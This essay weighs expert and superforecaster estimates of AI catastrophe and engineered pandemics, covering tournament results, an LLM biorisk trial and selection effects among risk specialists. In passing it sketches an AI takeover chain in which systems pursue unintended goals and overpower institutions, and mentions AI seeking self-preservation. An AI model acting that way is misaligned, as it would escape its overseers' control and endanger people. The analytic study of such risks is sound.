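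The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered AI's benefits and produced no new forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but by a smaller margin. Experts may therefore expect AI to change the world more than the other groups do, for good as well as ill, rather than being gloomier in general.

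A safeguard that slows AI down would give up those lives, so they matter to an official who is considering one. By the experts' medians, rapid progress adds four percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe by 2050. A catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, so that is at least 32 million expected deaths. Rapid progress would also save about 1.15 million people from the three diseases in 2050 alone. The experts expected it to add ten years to American life expectancy by 2100 and to raise economic growth too, so a proper comparison would need to include many more benefits.

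### Epidemics that people cause

The closest comparison for pandemics concerns large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. More than half of the experts reported experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

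The median expert gave 0.3%. The forecasters also considered 13 capabilities that LLMs might gain. The experts' median rose to 1.5% on the condition that an LLM matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the superforecasters' results as similar. An official would therefore get a similar estimate from either group, but one five times higher by using the conditional forecast instead of the baseline.

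That condition had already been met. Williams and her colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model could match the top virologists by April 2025, although the median forecaster had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply a risk of 1.5%.

Later forecasts didn't rise that far. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result. They asked about a slightly broader outcome, since an outbreak could also qualify by causing $1 trillion of damage, but the median was still 0.3%. The respondents were different people, and some may not have known about the virology test. People may also overestimate how much news will change their minds, in which case an official shouldn't adopt a conditional forecast just because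 its condition has come true.

The survey accompanied a laboratory trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs, some without their usual biological safeguards. Only 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the LLM group completed the three main tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

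| Success on all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. With so few people in each group, the differences were not statistically significant, though superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts in more than three-quarters of the resamplings Parry and colleagues ran.

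Most forecasters had expected the models to help far more than they did, so the result should have been reassuring. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the results, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The forecasts then moved closer together, which had barely happened in months of argument about AI in the 2022 tournament. It's hard to tell how much of the narrowing came from the trial, because respondents had also seen one another's forecasts. But unlike the debate about AI extinction, this one had an experiment that bore directly on the risk and a question about an event only a couple of years away.

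The new forecasts are also useful for judging safeguards, including the screening of synthetic DNA orders that the official might fund. Williams and colleagues asked experts about a world in which AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus. The experts put the yearly epidemic risk in that world at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' safety rules and the law required DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. Together, those measures would remove about 68% of the risk, though screening alone would presumably remove less. For the combined measures, *r* in the official's problem is 0.68, and they are worth buying for a year if they cost less than 0.85% of the loss from an epidemic.

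None of these figures can bound the probability of a catastrophe, which would kill at least 8,000 times as many people as the 100,000 in the question. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives some idea of the size of a typical epidemic in such forecasts. It estimates that AI could raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, less than a five-hundredth of the deaths in a catastrophe. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates.

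The groups were much further apart on catastrophe in 2022. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the median probability of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 3% among biological risk experts and 0.8% among superforecasters. For natural pathogens, the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, at 1% compared with 0.85%.

If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic stayed at 0.3% from 2026 to 2100, the chance of at least one would be about 20%. The experts' 3% would then mean that about one in seven futures with such an epidemic also has a catastrophe, and the superforecasters' 0.8% would mean one in 25. This calculation is rough because it mixes different surveys and because human-caused epidemics include laboratory accidents, which needn't involve an engineered pathogen. But it suggests that the groups may agree about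 how often people will start epidemics and disagree about how often one will become a catastrophe.

### How a lower threshold produces a higher probability

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reports much higher probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or spreading copies of themselves. That is about 70 times the 0.3% that LEAP's experts gave to an AI catastrophe by 2030.

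Most of that difference probably comes from the definition. In the Delphi study, a catastrophic outcome could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The second and third don't require any deaths. In 2025, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in the United States, so five years at that rate would pass $100 billion. Ordinary fraud could therefore reach the threshold, although AI is responsible for only some of those losses.

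LEAP's smaller harm event is a better comparison, since it also includes $100 billion of damage. The experts' forecasts imply about a 16% chance of it by 2031, much closer to the Delphi figure of 21.5%. The Delphi experts still seem more worried, because their figure is for only one of 24 risks, while LEAP's event can come from any kind of AI risk and requires only 50 deaths. The Delphi experts' broader definition of harm may explain part of the difference.

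The format may also have raised the Delphi figures. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so an expert who had no idea and split the points evenly would have given catastrophe 20%. The study also reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas LEAP reported medians.

People can easily repeat a figure without its definition. The opening sentence of Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave one-in-five odds that AI would either become dangerously good at making weapons or do harm that might cost millions of lives, but omitted the financial threshold. An official who read only that sentence might take 20% as the upper bound for the kind of catastrophe LEAP asked about.

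A high probability of a smaller loss can matter less than a low probability of a larger one. Even if every catastrophic outcome in the Delphi study involved a million deaths, a 21.5% chance would mean 215,000 expected deaths. LEAP's 0.3% chance of more than 800 million deaths means at least 2.4 million expected deaths, about eleven times as many.

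## Who counts as an expert on AI takeover or an engineered pandemic?

The "experts" behind the figures so far have included economists, virologists, staff at AI companies and graduate students. An official who wants experts to set one end of the range has to decide what they should be experts in. That is hard because each risk spans several disciplines.

### The questions inside each risk

For AI to take control of human affairs, companies would first have to build systems far more capable than today's. Those systems would have to pursue goals nobody intended and be able to overpower the institutions that might stop them, and governments would have to fail to respond in time. For an engineered pandemic to happen, someone would have to be able to make the pathogen, and someone would have to release it deliberately or let it escape from a laboratory. The pathogen would then have to spread widely,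 and the public-health response would have to fail to contain it.

| Risk | Question | Who knows most about it | Feedback on their judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | How capable will AI become? | Computer scientists, AI company staff | Frequent, from new models |
| AI takeover | Would it pursue unintended goals? | AI safety researchers | Some, from tests on existing models |
| AI takeover | Could it overpower institutions? | Security specialists, political scientists | Very little |
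| AI takeover | How would governments respond? | Policy researchers, political scientists | Some, from laws and smaller crises |
| Engineered pandemic | Is it technically feasible? | Virologists and other biologists | Some, from laboratory trials |
| Engineered pandemic | Would anyone intend it? | Specialists in terrorism and weapons programmes | Sparse |
| Engineered pandemic | How far would it spread? | Epidemiologists | Some, from natural outbreaks |
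| Engineered pandemic | How well would public health respond? | Public-health researchers | Some, from natural outbreaks |

*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes arguments that leading proponents and critics of AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and finds that the two sides disagree mostly about causes and predictions. So in principle, knowledge could settle at least some of the dispute. Expertise would be little help if they disagreed mainly because they had different values.

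But nobody's training covers all four questions about either risk. The probability of the whole chain is

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

where each term is the probability of one step given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose the official knows only that each term lies between 20% and 80%. The product could be anything from 0.16% to 41%. If computer scientists could show that the first term is exactly 50%, the range would still run from 0.4% to 26%. Even if three disciplines each supplied an exact answer of 50%, it would run from 2.5% to 10%, and the official's safeguard was worth funding above 4%. The ends of these ranges are unlikely, since every unknown term has to be extreme in the same direction, but complete knowledge of one step clearly doesn't get the official very far.

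The obvious remedy is to have specialists in the relevant discipline estimate each term. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* takes a similar approach, modeling attackers and their intentions, technical and operational success, escalation to an epidemic, and deaths. Its author thanks more than 30 people for discussions and interviews, including the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman and the biologist Kevin Esvelt.

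This is harder for AI takeover because a political scientist who estimates how governments would respond has to imagine an AI system that computer scientists can't yet describe.

People's estimates for specific routes to catastrophe may also be inconsistent with their estimates of the overall risk. In the 2022 tournament, biological risk experts assigned higher probabilities than superforecasters did to an engineered pathogen killing a large share of humanity. But Williams reports that the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for particular routes, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons. She suggests that one or both groups hadn't connected their overall estimates to the specific ones, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

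Governments have trouble combining the disciplines too. International Security's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, a policy brief on research with both peaceful and harmful uses, criticises many American assessments for focusing on narrow technical details and neglecting the social factors that affect terrorist threats. It also finds that the intelligence analysts who assess biological threats have only limited and ad hoc contact with science advisers. Assessments that focus on technical details may therefore still lack good technical advice.

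### What a lay person can check

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. Doing slightly better than everyone else isn't enough if everyone else is badly wrong, so a subject can have specialists but no experts.

He also separates the main questions in a field from questions about the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. Someone who knows the evidence and the arguments thoroughly can count as an expert in a weaker sense, even if their own conclusion is wrong. People who study AI takeover can so far show only that they are experts in the weaker sense.

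Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises directly, but may notice that one side keeps rebutting the other's points without getting a reply, which is some evidence that it knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, because skilled debaters can give them without knowing more. Looking for unanswered rebuttals produces no clear winner on AI, because in the 2023 adversarial collaboration each side could list the other's best arguments and had replies to them. The official can barely apply this test to pandemics. Williams explains that the tournament's organisers feared that debate might spread dangerous information, so they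 asked about catastrophe from pathogens only in separate surveys and didn't ask forecasters for their reasons.

Counting experts on each side works only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose X and Y both believe a hypothesis *H*. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds to the evidence only if

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, *H* is true) > P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, *H* is false)

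A guru's followers fail this condition, because they would agree with the guru whether the guru was right or wrong. So does anyone, however able, who has taken a probability of AI takeover from a respected colleague without checking the reasoning.

Credentials are easier to find, but they only certify knowledge of a discipline. A doctorate in virology doesn't show that its holder understands terrorists, and a much-cited machine learning paper isn't evidence of insight into how governments behave.

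Experts' interests can also bias their judgments. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI company staff have a financial interest in the industry's success. Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and this could apply to people who study catastrophic risks. An official could find possible biases on both sides and still not know which is larger.

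Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must know something others don't.

Whether a catastrophe occurs by 2100 is a poor test of which forecasters are more accurate. If one occurs, there may be nobody able to compare the forecasts. If none occurs, the result will hardly distinguish the two groups in the tournament, because the AI experts gave an 88% chance of no AI catastrophe and the superforecasters gave 97.87%. An official who initially thought either figure equally likely to be right would, after no AI catastrophe by 2100, be only about 53% confident in the superforecasters' figure.

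Philosophers still disagree about whether this approach can work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute for themselves, but argues that philosophers should give up the problem he posed.

### Where skilled judgment can develop

Goldman's tests compare people, whereas the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked which subjects allow anyone to become skilled. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition was remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they expected to disagree on many issues but agreed most of the time.

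Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Neonatal intensive care meets both conditions, and some nurses there can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it. Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first. They cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experienced experts made no better long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

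Neither catastrophe meets the conditions. No AI takeover has happened, so nobody has seen which warning signs come before one. Pandemic history is more useful, but only for some questions. Williams reports that teams in the tournament most often used a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year for a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, though they disagreed about how far back to look. For most questions about biological weapons, forecasters who counted only actual cases got a rate of zero.

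Experts can test their judgment on some of the steps that would lead to each catastrophe. Computer scientists can predict what next year's models will do and find out within months whether they were right. Epidemiologists can compare their forecasts of an outbreak with its course. Expert judgment is probably weakest on whether AI could overpower institutions and whether anyone would intend to cause a pandemic. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite lists intelligence analysts, along with stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly.

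Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" when professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they consider the normal case. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are cheap. Such people can be overconfident because their successes are real and they can't easily tell where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein add that weather forecasters and engineers typically decline to judge matters outside their competence. An official might therefore give some credit to an AI researcher who is willing to forecast capabilities but not extinction, even though that leaves a gap in the range.

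These conditions apply to intuition. An expert can also reason explicitly, for instance with a model of how a disease spreads, but somebody still has to choose the model's inputs. When there is no formula for an input, such as the chance that governments will act in time, they choose it largely by intuition.

### How studies have drawn the line

LEAP's organisers invited computer scientists with highly cited or highly rated papers, and economists who were prominent in general or for work on AI. They also invited people who had contributed to leading AI models or worked at well-funded AI companies, and research staff at influential policy institutions. The first report includes 61 computer scientists, 66 economists, 57 people from industry and 96 from policy, and the organisers give the four expert groups equal weight.

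*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that the groups' forecasts differed little in the first three waves, and rarely by a statistically significant amount. Individuals differed much more. Asked whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

So the official's choice among the four disciplines hardly matters for questions like these. But these waves covered AI's capabilities, adoption and social effects. Computer scientists and policy researchers who agree on those topics may still disagree about whether an AI system would seek power or whether a government could stop it.

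None of the four categories is for people who study catastrophic risk. The organisers did record which of the people they first planned to invite had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on such risks. They used a loose standard that included anyone whose work focused on AI safety or existential risk, and still counted only 14.3% of those people as having ties.

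The 2022 tournament classified 14 people as experts in biological risk. According to Williams, eight were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors and one was a professor, with some holding more than one role. Six worked on health security, and only one listed synthetic biology as a specialty. The organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, and Williams cautions that the 14 don't represent the field.

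Only seven of them answered the survey at the end. Their median probability for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens was 3%, so an official who used 3% as an upper bound would be relying on the fourth-highest of seven answers.

The 2025 study of AI's possible role in human-caused epidemics had a broader group of 46 experts, including faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. Only about 11 people were therefore in the biosecurity-only group and eight in the laboratory-only group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference between the disciplines.

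These experts also had to forecast AI's progress, which few of them had trained to do, and most predicted that AI would match top virologists years later than it did. The superforecasters made much the same mistake, so their general forecasting skill didn't make up for the knowledge they lacked.

Better evidence on biologists and biosecurity specialists comes from the trial that tested whether AI could help novices with laboratory work. The virologists knew the tasks best, yet their forecasts were the furthest from the results. Parry and colleagues used 12 questions with known answers to identify the 15 most accurate of the 77 forecasters. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were among the 17 virologists who took part. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of no virologists being in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that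 the cut-off of 15 was arbitrary, so this figure may make the evidence that virologists were less accurate look stronger than it is.

Fractionated expertise could explain the virologists' errors. They get feedback on their own experiments and on students they trained, but rarely watch beginners work with almost no instruction. The 15 people who forecast the laboratory step most accurately gave a median probability of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for everyone. The difference is small relative to the range of individual answers, so skill at forecasting that step didn't determine people's estimates of the overall risk.

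Intent has even less to do with laboratory biology. Many forecasters in the tournament doubted that states would want a weapon they couldn't aim, while others thought that states without nuclear weapons might value one as a deterrent. Biologists have no special training to judge these arguments about strategy.

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reports a Delphi survey of experts on that threat. The US government was then reviewing the dangers of some biological research, and planned to examine laboratory safety, whether the research could produce a weapon, and whether publishing it would make weapons easier to develop. Boddie and colleagues argued that an assessment first had to establish how likely biological weapons were to threaten national security, and how far legitimate research was at risk of misuse. They called this kind of assessment "fraught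 with uncertainty". Biologists can help judge the risk of misuse, but the likelihood of a threat to national security depends heavily on who might want such weapons.

### Does building AI qualify someone to judge the risk?

The sharpest dispute about expertise is between people who build AI systems and people who study how AI could cause a catastrophe.

The case for the builders is that they see every day how AI systems learn and fail, and new results regularly prove them wrong. Many arguments for takeover depend on claims about how trained systems will behave, and someone who has never trained one may not notice that a claim is false. Peter McCluskey expressed this sort of worry when he complained of seeing little machine-learning expertise among the tournament's participants. Knowing a literature well is also weak evidence of understanding its subject. An astrologer may know every argument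 for astrology and still be unable to predict anything, and a long study of AI takeover likewise makes someone an expert only in Goldman's weaker sense.

Defenders of the risk specialists reply that building AI teaches people about only the first question in the chain and part of the second. Being able to predict the next model's abilities doesn't teach an engineer how armies, courts or electricity grids would withstand an attack. Kahneman's concern about professionals who apply their knowledge to tasks it doesn't suit seems to fit well here.

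Some AI experts also don't know the arguments they reject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, finds that those least familiar with AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. An expert who dismisses a risk without hearing the main arguments for it deserves less weight on that point, whatever their technical record. But the correlation doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worry, because people who already worry are more likely to read them.

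Each group is mostly right about what the other lacks, but the two overlap, since AI companies employ safety researchers who build models and test them for unintended behaviour. These researchers are probably the best judges of the second question, although results from existing models may not carry over to far more capable ones. They have no such advantage in judging whether AI could overpower institutions or how governments would respond.

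Neither building AI nor specialising in risk qualifies someone to give the final probability with the authority of a nurse who recognises an infection. An official can reasonably rely on builders to forecast AI capabilities. Risk specialists are more useful for explaining how the steps to catastrophe might fit together and for pointing out routes that builders have overlooked. If either group offers a single figure for takeover, the official should ask what the group assumed about institutions and governments, and then put those assumptions to people who study them.

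## Do people who work on a risk overestimate it?

An official who asks risk specialists how a catastrophe might happen will usually also hear how likely they think it is. Many specialists took up the work because they already thought the risk was serious. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at one in a million will probably choose another career, so the specialists would be worried even if the evidence gave little reason for it. This is a selection effect, because whether someone joins the group depends on the belief the official wants to measure.

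### How a field can be too worried when nobody in it reasons badly

Suppose everyone with the relevant training estimates the probability of some catastrophe. Their estimates form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1%, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, so about two-thirds of them lie between 0.32% and 3.2%. Only the tenth of people with the highest estimates join the field.

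The median of the top tenth is the 95th percentile of the whole group, which on a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. The field's median is therefore

1% × 10^(1.645 × 0.5) ≈ 6.6%

while the people who stayed out have a median of about 0.9%. If chance alone made the estimates differ, the people in the field reasoned no worse than anyone else. They made ordinary errors, and joined because their errors happened to be upward.

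The official's safeguard was worth funding if the risk was above 4%. The least worried member of this field estimates the risk at 4.4%, so every member would recommend funding the safeguard, whereas about 11% of the whole group would. Consulting more members of the field wouldn't help, since they all joined for the same reason.

In practice, people also take jobs for the salary or because a friend persuaded them. If the correlation between someone's estimate and their inclination to join is 0.5, the field's median is only about 2.7%, and the official refuses. But real opinions vary far more than in this example. In the 2022 tournament, the 95th percentile of forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 37%, so a field made up of the most worried tenth of those forecasters would have a median of 37%.

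None of this shows that the field is wrong. Perhaps the people who joined had understood something the others hadn't, in which case the 1% is the figure that needs correcting. Let *k* be the share of the distance between 1% and 6.6%, on a logarithmic scale, that comes from better information. The corrected estimate is

1% × 6.6^*k*

which is 1% if the field's extra worry is all noise, 2.6% if half of it is knowledge and 6.6% if all of it is. The official should fund the safeguard if *k* is above about 0.73. Unfortunately, the field's estimates look the same whatever *k* is.

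A record of accurate forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem either. The tournament's experts matched its superforecasters on the short-run questions that the Forecasting Research Institute checked. We would expect this if the experts reasoned well but had entered their fields with unusual opinions about the distant future.

### Money, friends and arguments

Organisations that study a risk need donors who believe in it, and their staff might lose their jobs if the risk turned out to be tiny. This gives them an incentive to report high estimates, though perhaps a weaker one than it seems, since many of these people could earn more elsewhere. Pessimism can also drive donors away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that is now among the most pessimistic about AI, began by trying to bring about advanced AI quickly, according to a member of its staff. Its first big donor,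 Peter Thiel, stopped supporting it when he found it too gloomy.

Social ties may matter more. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI safety often become more worried. They meet well-informed colleagues, but they also leave behind friends who would have disagreed. Living among people who share a belief tends to strengthen it, whether or not it is true.

A field's estimates can rise further when people leave it. If the less worried half of the example field lost interest and left, the field's median estimate would rise from 6.6% to about 9.5% without anyone becoming more worried.

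At AI companies, most of these pressures push estimates down. Employees often own shares, and people who think AI may kill everyone are less likely to apply for jobs building it. Some worried people do join to work on safety, but if they become disillusioned and resign, the median estimate among the remaining staff falls. Machine-learning researchers elsewhere may also understate their worries for fear of sounding like cranks. One person who works on AI risk later noticed that they had given sceptical listeners lower probabilities than they usually gave.

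Selection also affects which arguments people hear. *But have they engaged with the arguments* discusses what happens when people listen to one argument after another and then stop. Suppose a case for concern has five steps, and at each step 40% of the remaining audience leave for reasons unrelated to its merits. Out of 1,000 people, about 78 reach the end, all of them believers, and they can truthfully say that everyone who has heard the whole case accepts it. Those who left rarely write long rebuttals, so newcomers find a well-developed case for concern and only a few quick objections to it.

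One commenter there concludes that arguments can provide only very limited evidence while this kind of selection persists, but accepts that critics' poor engagement with the arguments counts somewhat in their favour. The balance of arguments seems to affect opinion. When the research group AI Impacts informally polled Americans about arguments for AI risk, adding counterarguments reversed the arguments' effect on respondents' answers.

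### What people who work on AI risk believe

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nine people said 70% or more, and nobody said less than 5%.

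The question covered every cause, not only AI, and respondents interpreted disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment and thought it might not make the future bad. Another didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence after humans were gone. So an official can't compare the 25% directly with the tournament experts' 6% for extinction from any cause.

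The organisers acknowledged that the group was self-selected. A critic of the survey guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on these risks, and noted that many had read the same memos beforehand. No answer was below 5%, which could be because people who already believed the risk was high were more likely to be in the group, or because everyone who looked closely at the evidence found the risk substantial.

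The answers about resources are weak evidence against the idea that people inflate a risk to attract money. On average, respondents slightly favored putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. The question didn't specify whether the total budget was fixed, so "fewer" may only have meant that respondents thought other work was more neglected.

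An earlier survey better shows how much opinion varies within the field. In May 2021, a member of MIRI's staff sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They estimated the probability that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median was 20% and the mean about 30%. They also estimated the probability of the same outcome because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. For that question, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

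On the second question, the median answer was 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI. Both groups presumably knew the main arguments, so familiarity with them can't easily explain the gap. People may have chosen employers who shared their views or adopted their colleagues' views, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Another survey from around the same time had 75 respondents from some of the same organisations, and their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. The median in the MIRI employee's survey was 30%, even though its definition didn't include deliberate misuse. The gap may be partly because only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 10% survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the other. The format may also have mattered, since respondents to the 10% survey chose from a list with 14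 options below 10% and only two above 90%. An official who wanted the field's estimate in 2021 could have found either median in a reasonable survey.

Before the 2021 survey, its organiser repeated a 2017 prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the survey's first question. Among respondents from those organisations, 58% did. The organiser suggested that views had partly shifted since 2017, but Karger and colleagues found a similar error in the tournament, where strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

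Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't soon be proved wrong. That would explain why the same proponents made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. But the pattern is weak evidence of bias, because a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also explain it.

### Does learning about AI safety make people worry?

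If knowledge explains the field's high estimates, people who know more about AI safety should be more worried. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found this pattern. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

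Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, agreed slightly less often with the broader claim that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. About a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, which also funded the survey.

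Even a strong correlation would fit both explanations, since people who already worry have more reason to learn the concepts. The survey's terms also came mostly from the writings of people who take the risk seriously, so familiarity with them partly measures exposure to one side. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares relying on AI experts' views to concluding that most philosophers are theists because most specialists in the philosophy of religion are. Those specialists know more about the arguments for God, but religious people are also more likely to choose the subject. Researchers who have hardly thought about AI's social impact aren't a neutral comparison either, since they may be calm only because they haven't looked into it.

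One part of Field's survey can separate the two explanations, because he randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't discuss existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. This counts against the idea that merely hearing the case makes experts worry. It is weak evidence about the effect of years of study, since each text took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

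### Who joined the tournament, and who stayed

The 2022 tournament's experts had also chosen to take part. In a questionnaire, 44% of them said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters, and 42% said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The gap between the groups' forecasts may therefore partly reflect involvement in this community, rather than the difference between subject knowledge and forecasting skill.

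About 39 of the 80 experts and 72 of the 89 superforecasters stayed to the end, based on reported dropout rates of 51% and 19%. If everyone who left each group had come from the same end of its range of opinion, the experts' median would have moved to about the 25th or 75th percentile of the original group, and the superforecasters' only to about the 40th or 60th.

With the spread in the example above, dropout alone could therefore have changed the experts' median by a factor of up to 2.2, and the superforecasters' by up to 1.3. The AI experts' median for AI extinction fell by half. Dropout could explain that whole change, but only if the most worried people left, and AI experts may not have dropped out at the same rate as other experts.

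One reader of the results thought that personality might explain both the dropout and the forecasts. Spending months on forecasting is normal for a superforecaster but odd for a scientist, so the experts who signed up may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including AI takeover. A participant suggested that people dropped out because they ran out of energy. A personality questionnaire at sign-up would have helped test the personality explanation.

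### Is biosecurity any different?

The most detailed charge that pandemic risk is exaggerated comes from the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*. He reports that leading effective altruists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1% and 3.3%. He examines Toby Ord's case for a 1-in-30 risk from engineered pandemics and finds that Ord cites facts sceptics also accept but gives little argument connecting them to that estimate.

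For example, Ord describes leaks from laboratories that work on dangerous pathogens. Thorstad replies that a thousand-page report for the US government on such research modelled at most 80 million deaths, about a tenth of the number needed for a catastrophe, and never mentioned existential risk. Ord also notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists, but an expert whom Thorstad quotes thinks it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord asks what will happen once groups like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo can create a pandemic. Thorstad objects that Ord hasn't shown that advances in biotechnology would let such a group destroy humanity.

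Thorstad also questions Ord's 1-in-10,000 figure for natural pandemics, doubting that anyone thinks 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. A reader replied that one should instead imagine 10,000 different pandemics, some of which might kill more than half of the people they infect. The same reader thought that evidence about amateur biology in 2023 is a poor guide to what amateurs could do in 2085. Another reader answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve as well, and that past laboratory accidents could still inform a forecast.

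The reply about 2085 seems right to me as far as it goes, but it supports uncertainty more than it supports 1 in 30.

Other critics object that Thorstad cites only a few papers and panels to support his claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate.

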